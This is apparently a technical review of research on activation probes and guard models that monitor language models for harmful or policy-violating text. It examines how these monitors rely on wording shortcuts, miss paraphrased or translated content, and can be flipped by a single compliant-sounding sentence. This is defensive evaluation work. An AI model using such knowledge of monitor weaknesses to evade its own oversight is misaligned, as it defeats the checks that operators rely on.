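Suppose a detector gives a text a 99% probability of being disallowed, and that figure is accurate when half of all texts are violations. If only one in 10,000 texts is a violation, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 1:101, or a probability of about 1%. The detector's TPR and FPR at any threshold stay the same.

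An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag any text whose true probability of being a violation is above about 0.1%, which includes a text at 1%. But if the detector reports that 1% as "99%", reviewers will expect a violation in almost every such text and find one in only about one in a hundred.

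## Do the detectors respond to harm or to the wording that accompanies it?

The detectors probably respond to both, and most published tests can't show how much each contributes. Harmful prompts in a dataset tend to share phrasing and vocabulary, and researchers usually take the harmless prompts from a different source. A detector can therefore score well on such data by recognising the source instead of the harm. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of detector only by using texts where harmful-sounding wording and actual harm don't occur together, such as a harmless question about how to kill a Python process.

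### How a dataset can give its labels away

The simplest example is the full stop at the end of every AdvBench prompt. Llorente-Saguer found that only 0.1% of Alpaca prompts end in punctuation, and that none do in HarmBench or JailbreakBench, two other collections of harmful requests. A detector that flagged every prompt ending in a full stop would catch all the harmful prompts in AdvBench and wrongly flag one in a thousand Alpaca prompts, but it would catch none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

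(The same count gives 0% for XSTest, which consists largely of questions, so the figures may not be exact. The shortcut would work equally well if the full stops were on the harmless prompts.)

A probe that uses the last token of a bare prompt is especially prone to learning punctuation instead of harm, because that token may be the full stop itself. A full stop's activation differs from an ordinary word's from the first layer onwards, and the training data contains no evidence that the difference is irrelevant. Engineers can strip punctuation but not sentence form, vocabulary or the prompt writers' style.

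### Probes that fail on the next dataset

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes rely on such shortcuts. The probes used the last token's activation at the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. It was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each.

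Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then took probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, and applied them to three datasets not used to train them. The ranges below cover the seven models.

| Harmful training set | Accuracy on the training sources | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
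| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 12.1–43.4% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0.4–15.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 4.8–11.0% |

The probe for Gemma-3-27B with ForbiddenQuestions did worst. It caught none of the HarmBench prompts but flagged about 10% of Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only adds up the evidence from each word or short phrase, did nearly as well as the probes on the training sources. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore tell these datasets apart without any understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes do it the same way.

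In the same study, probes on three models were still 94% to 98% accurate at the first layer, where the last token's vector includes little context. A detector that can separate two datasets with almost no context is probably not responding to what the requests mean.

### Bread in place of bombs

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous words while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then applied the probes trained on the original prompts to the cleaned ones.

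Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. Since the cleaned prompts are harmless, this means that the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them. (One caption in the paper describes the probes as keeping high accuracy on cleaned prompts, which is the reverse of what the figures show.)

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing the phrasing and keeping the harmless meaning. Most of the false alarms disappeared.

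| Model | Cleaned AdvBench flagged | After paraphrase | Cleaned HarmBench flagged | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that phrasing caused the false alarms, but Wang and colleagues didn't paraphrase the harmful originals. That test would have shown whether the probes respond to harm as well as phrasing, since probes that respond almost entirely to phrasing would miss the paraphrased versions.

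The cleaned prompts also read oddly, because GPT-4o was instructed to replace dangerous words with harmless ones that sound or look similar. The example in its instructions replaced "launder money" with "lauder clothes". Such text is unlike both the harmful and the harmless training prompts, so a high false-alarm rate on it may overstate the rate on sensible requests with the same phrasing.

XSTest avoids this problem because its prompts are ordinary English. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which suggests that the probes also respond to trigger words such as "kill". Sadhu and colleagues' Internal Compliance Score flagged 44%, and a word-count classifier in the same study flagged 41%.

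When asked a yes-or-no question about whether each prompt was harmful, three of the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But they asked the question only about the original datasets, not about the cleaned prompts, where a model would have to recognise harm without relying on the phrasing.

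### Did the ranking fail, or only the threshold?

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold but not AUROC, so a probe could fail their test even if it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. For example, if scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is −3 for harmless prompts and −1 for a new harmful dataset, a threshold of 0 catches only 16% of the harmful prompts, even though the AUROC is 0.92.

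Even the results on cleaned prompts don't show whether the detector ranks harmful prompts above their cleaned copies. If 99% of the harmful originals and 75% of the cleaned copies score above the threshold, the AUROC between them could be anything from 0.25 to 0.99, depending on the order of the scores on each side of the threshold. Anyone who uses that threshold will get the false alarms, but they don't show whether the direction fails to separate requests about bread from requests about bombs or merely scores bread higher than Alpaca's instructions.

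Each probe was also trained on only one harmful and one harmless source. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench contain instructions. A probe that had partly learned to tell questions from instructions would miss most of AdvBench, as these probes did. The failures therefore show what can happen with one source per class, and a probe trained on more varied sources might do better.

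However, detectors trained on a single pair of sources can still rank harmful text above harmless text. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to AdvBench and Alpaca without final punctuation, and the average AUROCs over his 12 models show that these directions also worked on harmful collections kept out of training.

| Harmful test set | Against Alpaca | Against harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
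| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The XSTest prompts were slightly easier to separate from harmful prompts than the Alpaca prompts were, but they should have been harder if trigger words drove the score. Both training sets consist of instructions, so the directions were less able to separate them by sentence form. This may explain part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results, though the layer, pooling and model size also differed.

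XSTest's questions might still score low partly because they look different from AdvBench's prompts. A stricter test compares XSTest's harmful prompts with its harmless ones, which use similar words and forms. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction to a pool of seven safety datasets that didn't include XSTest, and it separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.931. A direction fitted to compliance data scored 0.502. Some directions therefore respond to more than trigger words, at least when they are fitted to several datasets.

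### Training on hard negatives

The obvious remedy is to add hard negatives, which are harmless prompts with suspicious phrasing, to the training data. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for suspicious phrasing and one for harm. Without hard negatives, the harmful training prompts are at (1, 1) and the harmless ones at (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 1). If the detector scores an activation by its dot product with this difference, a hard negative at (1, 0) and a harmful request in innocent phrasing at (0, 1) both score 1, and no threshold can separate them.

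If hard negatives make up half of the harmless examples, the harmless mean moves to (0.5, 0) and the difference becomes (0.5, 1). The hard negative then scores 0.5 and the innocently phrased harmful request scores 1. If innocently phrased requests also make up half of the harmful examples, the difference becomes (0, 1), and phrasing no longer affects the score. The training data therefore needs both hard negatives and harmful text that doesn't sound harmful.

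Neither study tests this. Wang and colleagues could have retrained their probes with some of the cleaned prompts as harmless examples, but used them only for testing, and Llorente-Saguer used XSTest only for evaluation. Hard negatives can also introduce a new shortcut. If GPT-4o writes all of them, a probe can learn to treat GPT-4o's odd substitutions as a sign that a prompt is harmless. It would then do well on similar prompts without improving on a security analyst's questions.

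### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

Sadhu and colleagues checked how much of this problem lies in the benchmarks. They compared their activation score with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, on seven public benchmarks for compliance with written rules.

| Benchmark | Where the labels come from | AUROC, word counts | AUROC, activation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Verdicts built into the dialogue | 0.982 | 0.784 |
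| AIReg-Bench | Human experts | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| SafePyramid | The choice of rule | above 0.90 | 0.871 |
| OmniCompliance | Enforcement texts | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| CompliBench | Verdicts built into the dialogue | 0.879 | 0.700 |
| FlexBench | Moderation labels | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| IFEval | A program that checks the reply | 0.574 | 0.628 |

They judge that the first four benchmarks cannot show whether a detector understands rules, and that CompliBench is borderline. AIReg-Bench has expert labels, but the style of its documents still predicts the label. In SafePyramid, the wording of the rule predicts the label, but the conversation alone does not.

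OmniCompliance is on the list even though the activation score beats word counts there. Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their score must clearly beat the best of several trivial baselines in at least 12 of 20 domains, and it did so in 11. The strongest baseline, a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews, ranked violations above compliant cases with a mean AUROC of 0.914, despite having no training on regulation. Descriptions of violations evidently sound negative, even with the recorded outcome deleted from each case. That deletion lowered the activation score's AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952.

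The word-count classifier scored 0.982 on DynaBench when it was trained on some of the test conversations and tested on the rest. When it was trained on the benchmark's separate training set, its F1 was 0.51 to 0.61, which is close to guessing. Sadhu and colleagues therefore conclude that the shortcut limits what the benchmark can show, but that word counts don't beat Rachmil and colleagues' whitening detector in a direct comparison.

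On OmniCompliance, the activations contain information beyond the wording. Sadhu and colleagues removed from their score whatever vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy could predict, and the remainder still had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions treated the same way. But adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of a case reversed 72.4% of the violations the score had caught, compared with only 3.4% for a detector based on word counts. Stating the opposite verdict at the start had almost no effect, as expected from a score that uses only the last token.

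### Verdicts that ignore the rule

A compliance detector has to judge a case against a particular rule, so its verdict on the same case should change when the rule does. Sadhu and colleagues call the failure to take the rule into account *rule blindness*. When they refitted their score after deleting the rule from every OmniCompliance text, AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. It was also 0.955 when each case was paired with a rule from an unrelated domain. With the rule but no case, it fell to 0.563.

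On OmniCompliance, each case comes with the rule that someone applied to it, and this result shows that a detector doesn't need that rule. The result therefore can't show what a detector would do if the rule mattered.

A first attempt to make the score depend on the rule paired each of 208 cases with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. The existing score did not distinguish the two versions (AUROC 0.502). A logistic probe trained on the pairs reached 0.874, but it may only have learned to classify prohibitive wording as a violation.

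### Two rules crossed with two cases

The final design removes this shortcut. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below a certain balance. The example includes two versions of this rule and two accounts that each hold $2,500.

| Limits in the rule | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | violation | compliant |
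| Retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | compliant | violation |

Each rule appears in one violating pair and one compliant pair, and so does each account, so neither text alone predicts the label. There are 200 such groups of four, from eight regulatory domains. Comparing two numbers determines each label, so no one has to judge it.

Adding up evidence from the two texts doesn't help either. If the rules contribute $f_0$ and $f_1$ to a score and the accounts contribute $g_a$ and $g_b$, then

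$$\underbrace{(f_0+g_a)+(f_1+g_b)}_{\text{the two violations}} = \underbrace{(f_0+g_b)+(f_1+g_a)}_{\text{the two compliant cases}}$$

The two violations together have the same total as the two compliant cases, so a detector that counts words has no threshold that puts both violations above it and both compliant cases below. A linear probe might separate them, because the model's layers can combine the rule with the case before the probe reads the activation. The test shows whether the model has combined them by the last token and whether the detector picks up the result.

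| Detector | AUROC | All four verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Whitening | 0.498 | 0% |
| Best probe retrained on crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Random guessing would get all four right 6.25% of the time. The best retrained probe was a small neural network on Qwen3-8B, while probes on a one-billion-parameter model did no better than chance even after retraining. No model in this test had more than eight billion parameters, so probes on much larger models might find a stronger signal.

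Latent Policy Guard is a guard model built to apply whatever policy the operator supplies, but its verdicts seem to depend more on whether a rule on the right topic is present than on what that rule permits. When Sadhu and colleagues gave it the violated rule among several irrelevant ones, it flagged 182 of 200 violations. Replacing the violated rule with its permissive counterpart changed only 7.1% of those verdicts, although the guard named the right rule as the relevant one 91% to 95% of the time. Deleting the rule changed 44.5%.

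Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that mostly solved the problem. The same Llama model performed at chance when it gave a one-token verdict but got most groups right when it wrote out its reasoning first. Writing probably helps because the model can state the account type, look up the limit and compare the numbers in separate steps, using each result in the next.

There is less evidence for this than for the failures. Sadhu and colleagues ran the reasoning version on only 40 of the 200 groups, with one prompt, and the 74.4% matches 29 of 39, so one group seems to be missing. Reasoning also used more computation than the other methods. The result shows that the cases are solvable, but not that reasoning is the only way to solve them.

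### GAVEL: rules outside the detector

Another approach is to keep the rule out of the network. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to recognise 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, discussing taxation or telling someone to click a link. An operator then combines these elements in a logical rule. For example, the rule for tax scams requires both a threat and a discussion of taxation, so either alone is allowed.

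The activations for each element are recorded from the attention outputs of several layers while the model revises a short example and, as instructed, thinks about that element. A small recurrent network trains on 300 examples per element and estimates which elements are present at each new token. In the experiments, an element counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, and a rule fires when its conditions hold.

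One study used Mistral-7B to compare a detection method with an ordinary activation classifier trained on whole categories of misuse. It included 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects for each of nine categories.

| | Category classifier | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| False alarms, phishing look-alikes | 35% | 0% |
| False alarms, election look-alikes | 12% | 2% |
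| False alarms, mean of nine categories | 7% | under 1% |

On more natural data, GAVEL flagged 0.8% of conversations from DialogueSum and 8.8% from UltraChat. Oddly, ordinary chats triggered more false alarms than conversations designed to be difficult. GPT-4.1 wrote the training examples, the misuse conversations and the look-alikes, so the detector may partly depend on that model's style.

GAVEL can't be rule-blind in the way a probe can, because editing its logical rule changes the verdict directly, with no retraining. But the rule can only refer to elements that the detector recognises. The bank example would need an element for "balance above the limit for this type of account", and detecting it would require the same comparison that the other one-pass detectors failed to make. The rules can also be cruder than the policies they represent. The election propaganda rule fires on any created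 content about electoral politics, which seems to include a neutral voter guide.

Individual elements could still respond to wording. The examples were in English, yet the detector caught 86% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with at most 2% false alarms. This is the best evidence against a simple dependence on words. But Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't include a word-count baseline in their main comparisons or test whether swapping rules gives the right verdict on the same conversation. Sadhu and colleagues cite GAVEL but didn't run it on their crossed cases.

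### Controls for a credible detector study

A study that claims to detect harm or rule-breaking, and not just wording, needs several inexpensive checks:

- **Simple baselines.** Word counts should use the same training and test texts as the detector. Sentiment, length and final punctuation deserve their own baselines, since the film-review direction beat word counts in most of Sadhu and colleagues' domains.
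- **Random directions.** These should go through the same search for a layer as the real one. More data doesn't remove the advantage that the search gives them: in a sentiment task, random directions still reached 0.586 with 2,000 pairs.
- **Matched texts in both directions.** Harmless texts need suspicious wording, and harmful texts need innocent wording. A study that paraphrases one class should paraphrase the other in the same way.
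- **Several sources for each class.** At least one harmful and one harmless source should stay out of training, the choice of layer and the choice of threshold.
- **Ranking and error rates.** AUROC on the new texts shows whether the direction still works, and the error rates at the old threshold show what an operator would experience.
- **Changed rules.** A detector for written policies should face the same case under rules that require opposite verdicts, in a design where neither text predicts the label. At least one method has to solve these cases, because otherwise a detector's failure could mean that the cases are faulty.

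## Do detectors work on unfamiliar datasets and on changed models?

Detectors usually keep some of their accuracy on a new dataset of a familiar kind, but they may do no better than guessing on a different kind of disallowed content. Updating the monitored model often makes little difference, though one detector lost most of its detection rate in a test of four model families. If engineers have kept their labelled texts, they can quickly refit a direction to an updated model, but a new kind of content requires new labels.

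### New sources of familiar content

Sadhu and colleagues tested how well a detector works on a new source by fitting a direction to ten datasets and applying it to an eleventh. They left out each dataset in turn: OmniCompliance, three sets of professional-conduct cases from the TRIDENT benchmark, and seven safety datasets. They ran the same test on a word-count classifier.

| Dataset left out | Direction from the other ten | Word counts from the other ten | Direction fitted on the dataset itself |
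|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 | 0.976 |
| TRIDENT, finance | 0.737 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| TRIDENT, law | 0.549 | 0.865 | 0.777 |
| TRIDENT, medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| ToxicChat | 0.706 | 0.674 | 0.846 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.898 |
| AEGIS 1.0 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.833 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.661 | 0.780 |
| WildGuard | 0.718 | 0.623 | 0.864 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.800 |
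| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.703 | 0.810 |
| Mean | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.849 |

Some of the signal clearly carries over, since random directions averaged an AUROC of only 0.557. But if the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, the drop in AUROC from 0.849 to 0.728 reduces the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate from about 19% to about 7%.

The direction in activation space ties with word counts only because of one dataset, OmniCompliance, where it is far ahead. Across the other ten datasets, word counts lead by 0.749 to 0.723, so for most of these sources there is little sign that the direction generalises better than word counts.

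The loss is also hard to predict. On BeaverTails and the medical cases, the direction from other sources did as well as a direction fitted on the dataset itself, but on the legal cases it did slightly worse than random directions.

Detectors seem to do worse when the data comes from a new source than when it covers a new subject. Sadhu and colleagues applied directions learned on one of the 20 regulatory domains in OmniCompliance to the others, and they performed almost as well there. Those domains share a layout, a writing style and a way of assigning labels, while two separate datasets may share none of these.

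### New kinds of content

Sadhu and colleagues also withheld a whole family of datasets at a time, because leaving out one safety dataset still leaves six others in the training data. A direction fitted only to the four compliance datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.552 on the seven safety datasets and did not exceed 0.60 on any of them. A direction fitted only to the safety datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.476 on the compliance datasets.

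The 0.476 combines very different results. The safety direction reached 0.784 on OmniCompliance but only 0.294 on TRIDENT's finance cases and 0.314 on its legal cases. On those finance and legal cases, flagging texts at random would work better than flagging the ones with the highest scores.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that directions transfer within a family but fail across families. Their pairwise results, which come from fitting a direction to each dataset separately and testing it on all the others, only partly support this. The AUROCs below are averages of those results by group, excluding each direction's own dataset.

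| Fitted on | Tested on OmniCompliance | Tested on TRIDENT | Tested on safety datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | – | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| One TRIDENT set | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| One safety dataset | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

OmniCompliance behaves more like a safety dataset than like TRIDENT, although the paper classes both as compliance datasets. This may be because its cases describe wrongdoing in negative language, as many safety texts do. A dataset's category is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will transfer to it, so an operator should test the detector on a small labelled sample of the dataset.

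Fitting one direction to every kind of content can make detection worse. Adding the four compliance datasets to the seven safety datasets lowered the direction's AUROC from 0.931 to 0.855 on XSTest and from 0.767 to 0.687 on WildJailbreak. The difference of means averages over all the training data, so unrelated violations shift the direction away from the one that works best for harmful prompts. Using a separate detector for each kind of content avoids this, and each detector adds only one dot product per text.

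### From synthetic examples to real text

McKenzie and colleagues report the most encouraging results on new sources, using probes that detect high-stakes conversations. Their study shows how well a probe for a broad concept can generalise, but it doesn't test a probe for policy violations. A high-stakes conversation may be allowed, such as a question about sudden chest pain, which a chatbot should answer. A rule can also be broken when the stakes are low, as when an agent wrongly refuses a 15% discount.

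GPT-4o wrote all of the roughly 8,000 training texts. When McKenzie and colleagues asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words, so they divided the task into steps. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations. In one pair, a school class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another class runs a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible. The messages vary in tone, length, style and language. The researchers then removed texts whose stakes were ambiguous or in which words such as "minor" revealed the label.

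They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six other datasets.

| Test set | Type of stakes | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Harm to others | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Various | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Various | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical | 604 |
| Mental Health | Harm to others, political | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Medical | 86 |

People wrote the texts in all of these except ToolACE, which is synthetic. The mean AUROC was 0.916. Probes on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.913 and 0.887, so the result doesn't depend on one very large model. A word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic texts did much worse than the probes, unlike in Sadhu and colleagues' test.

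At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts, and its detection rate was low on every dataset except MT Samples. It also did worse on Mental Health than nearly all the language models in the comparison, and the researchers could not identify why. The probe still depended somewhat on individual words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

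Training the probe further on 32 examples from the new source, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, raised its AUROC considerably. With more examples, it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the same texts. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both synthetic and real data did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

### Why the results differ so much

Differences in the target concept probably explain much of the gap between 0.916 and 0.728. McKenzie and colleagues changed the text between training and testing but kept the question the same, and GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test sets. Sadhu and colleagues' eleven datasets define violations differently, so a detector could learn ten of the definitions perfectly and still misclassify texts under the eleventh. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous texts from their test sets, which makes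 the task easier. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but the 0.916 still partly measures how well a probe reproduces those labels on clear cases.

Broad training data also helps, but not mainly because it contains more texts. Sadhu and colleagues fitted each direction to around 2,900 texts, but about 200 had worked almost as well. The synthetic data has the advantage of pairing each high-stakes message with a low-stakes one of the same tone, length and language, so those features can't predict the label, as they might in a dataset collected from elsewhere.

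The detectors also differed. Sadhu and colleagues used activations at the last token of a model with one billion parameters, while the probe that scored 0.916 used activations at every token of a model with 70 billion. Last-token probes consistently did badly in McKenzie and colleagues' own comparison.

The choice of harmless test prompts can change a detector's result, even when the harmful prompts come from the same collection. Sadhu and colleagues' safety direction reached an AUROC of only 0.649 on JailbreakBench. They presumably used JailbreakBench's own harmless requests, which cover the same topics as its harmful ones. Results were much higher for Llorente-Saguer, who compared JailbreakBench's harmful requests with harmless prompts from Alpaca and XSTest.

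Finally, the studies use different metrics. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at the old threshold, not AUROC, so some of their probes' failures may come from the threshold. None of these studies varies the possible causes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each cause matters. The tests also provide little evidence about how detectors perform against determined users, who can lower a detector's detection rate with inputs chosen to defeat it.

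### A new version of the monitored model

Training changes a model's weights, so the same prompt produces different activations before and after an update. To test whether a detector still works after an update, Llorente-Saguer fitted a difference-of-means direction to the base version of each of four small models and applied each one to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The table compares these directions with ones fitted to the instruction-tuned models.

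| Family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC, base direction | AUROC, refitted | TPR at 1% FPR, base direction | TPR at 1% FPR, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

In three model families, the old direction lost at most 0.01 in AUROC and about seven percentage points in the share of harmful prompts caught. In Gemma-3, that share fell from 75.1% to 17.5%, even though the AUROC was 0.922. An engineer who checked only AUROC could easily have missed the failure.

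The 17.5% detection rate already assumes a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the instruction-tuned model, so the problem was the direction, and a new threshold wouldn't have fixed it. Refitting the direction restored the detection rate and needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the same number as the original fit. Instruction tuning had evidently moved the information about harm to a different direction. Llorente-Saguer doesn't know why this happened in Gemma-3 and not in the other model families.

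Performance fell less after smaller changes to the model. Directions fitted to the instruction-tuned models lost at most 0.003 in AUROC on the abliterated versions, whose weights were edited to remove refusals. In Qwen3.5 models of two to nine billion parameters, AUROC stayed within 0.008 of that of a refitted direction, though the four-billion-parameter model lost up to nine points in detection rate. An ordinary update to a deployed model probably resembles these cases more than the step from a base model to a chat model, but four model families are too few to estimate how often a failure like Gemma-3's occurs.

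Sadhu and colleagues tested how few examples are needed to refit a detector. They fitted a new direction from ten labelled pairs on each of nine models, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for medicine, code and safety, and used separate labelled texts to choose the layer and threshold. AUROC on regulatory cases was between 0.948 and 0.962, and the fine-tuned versions were within 0.007 of the models they came from. Refitting adapted the detector to new models, but the compliance direction was still close to chance on unrelated benchmarks.

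An organisation should therefore store its labelled texts as well as the finished direction. After each update, it can run the texts through the new model, compare the old direction with a refitted one at a low false-positive rate, and replace the old one if it performs worse.

### New languages

Two 2026 studies disagree about whether a detector fitted to English works in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 languages on three model families. A harmfulness direction from widely used languages separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in languages with little training data, while the models' refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Scores shifted between languages, but resetting the threshold with a few examples in the target language recovered many of the lost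 refusals.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this result depends on harmless prompts that are too easy to recognise. They trained logistic probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The easy test compares AdvBench with Alpaca, and the hard test compares XSTest's harmful prompts with its harmless look-alikes. (The paper describes both halves of XSTest as safe, but the numbers of prompts match its 200 unsafe and 250 safe ones.)

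| Language | Easy test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
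| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

On the easy test, every language looks safe to deploy in. On the hard test, the probe is little better than guessing in Amharic.

Bad translations could cause such a drop, so Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same score, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This makes translation quality a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, because a harmful XSTest prompt can differ from its harmless look-alike by a single word, and an average over whole prompts could hide errors in those words.

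The way a model splits words into tokens may also affect detector performance. For text equivalent to one English word, Qwen2.5 needs about eight tokens in Telugu and about one in Mandarin. But Hindi needs more than five, and performance dropped little there. Nine languages are also too few to separate this effect from that of the amount of training data.

Another problem is that every foreign-language test prompt was a translation of an English training prompt. Each activation has 3,584 numbers and there were only 450 prompts, so a probe can partly memorise individual prompts. It may then classify a French translation correctly because the translation's activation resembles that of the English original. The high scores may therefore overstate how well the probe works, and the low scores may partly reflect differences between the activations for Amharic translations and those for the English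 originals.

Balani and Panda conclude that the model represents harm more weakly in these languages, but their experiment can't establish this because they never fitted a probe to prompts in the target language. In Gemma-3, the old direction also failed while a new one worked well, and the same could be true of Amharic.

For an operator, the most useful guide is the AUROC on harmless look-alikes in each language. If it is high, a new threshold may be enough, as Aziz and colleagues found. If it is low, the operator can collect labelled examples in that language and refit the probe. If the refitted probe also fails, the operator can translate the conversation into English before scoring it, though this adds delay and can introduce errors.

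## How do activation detectors compare and combine with separate classifier models?

Activation detectors can perform as well as guard models with much less computation if they are trained on labelled texts similar to those they will screen. In many published comparisons, only the detector has had such training, so the results probably overstate its lead. The two kinds of detector also make different mistakes, which is one reason to combine them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tested systems in which a probe screens every text and a language model judges the doubtful ones.

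### SIREN against four guard models

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SIREN that uses every layer of a model. For each layer, they average the activations over all tokens and train a linear probe on the result, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They keep only the coordinates with the largest weights and call these safety neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, one setting keeps 571 of about 32,700 coordinates. They then give more weight to layers whose probes did well on validation texts, join the selected coordinates into one vector and train a small neural network on it.

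SIREN was compared with four guard models. For each guard, SIREN used activations from the general-purpose model that the guard was built from. The scores are macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts), averaged over seven benchmarks.

| General-purpose model | SIREN | Guard model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | 70.7% |
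| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 77.0% |

SIREN was trained on 236,528 examples from the same seven benchmarks, so this was an in-domain test for SIREN. The benchmarks define harm differently, and SIREN could learn each definition from the labels. The guard models ran as released, with their developers' definitions of harm. A fairer test would train the guard models on the same examples, or at least adjust their thresholds.

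SIREN's lead over the stronger guards is also uneven across benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-4B beat SIREN on two of the seven, ToxicChat and WildGuard. About half of SIREN's average lead over Qwen3Guard-4B came from OpenAI Moderation, where SIREN scored 91.2% and Qwen3Guard-4B scored 78.3%.

Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the guard models' own activations. This raised F1 from 83.4% to 87.6% for Qwen3Guard-4B and from 77.0% to 87.1% for LlamaGuard3-8B. Both results are within a point of what SIREN achieved with the general-purpose models. The guards' activations therefore contained the information needed for better verdicts. The improvement came from how SIREN used that information and from the labels it was trained on.

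On Qwen3-4B, a simpler probe, the best linear one on a single layer, reached about 79%, roughly four points below the guard model, even though it had the same in-domain training.

The best evidence that SIREN's lead isn't only due to in-domain training comes from Think, a benchmark that SIREN never trained on. Qwen3Guard's developers created Think from human-labeled reasoning that three models wrote in response to harmful prompts. SIREN beat the guards on all three models' reasoning, and its F1 was on average 11.2 points higher than LlamaGuard3-8B's.

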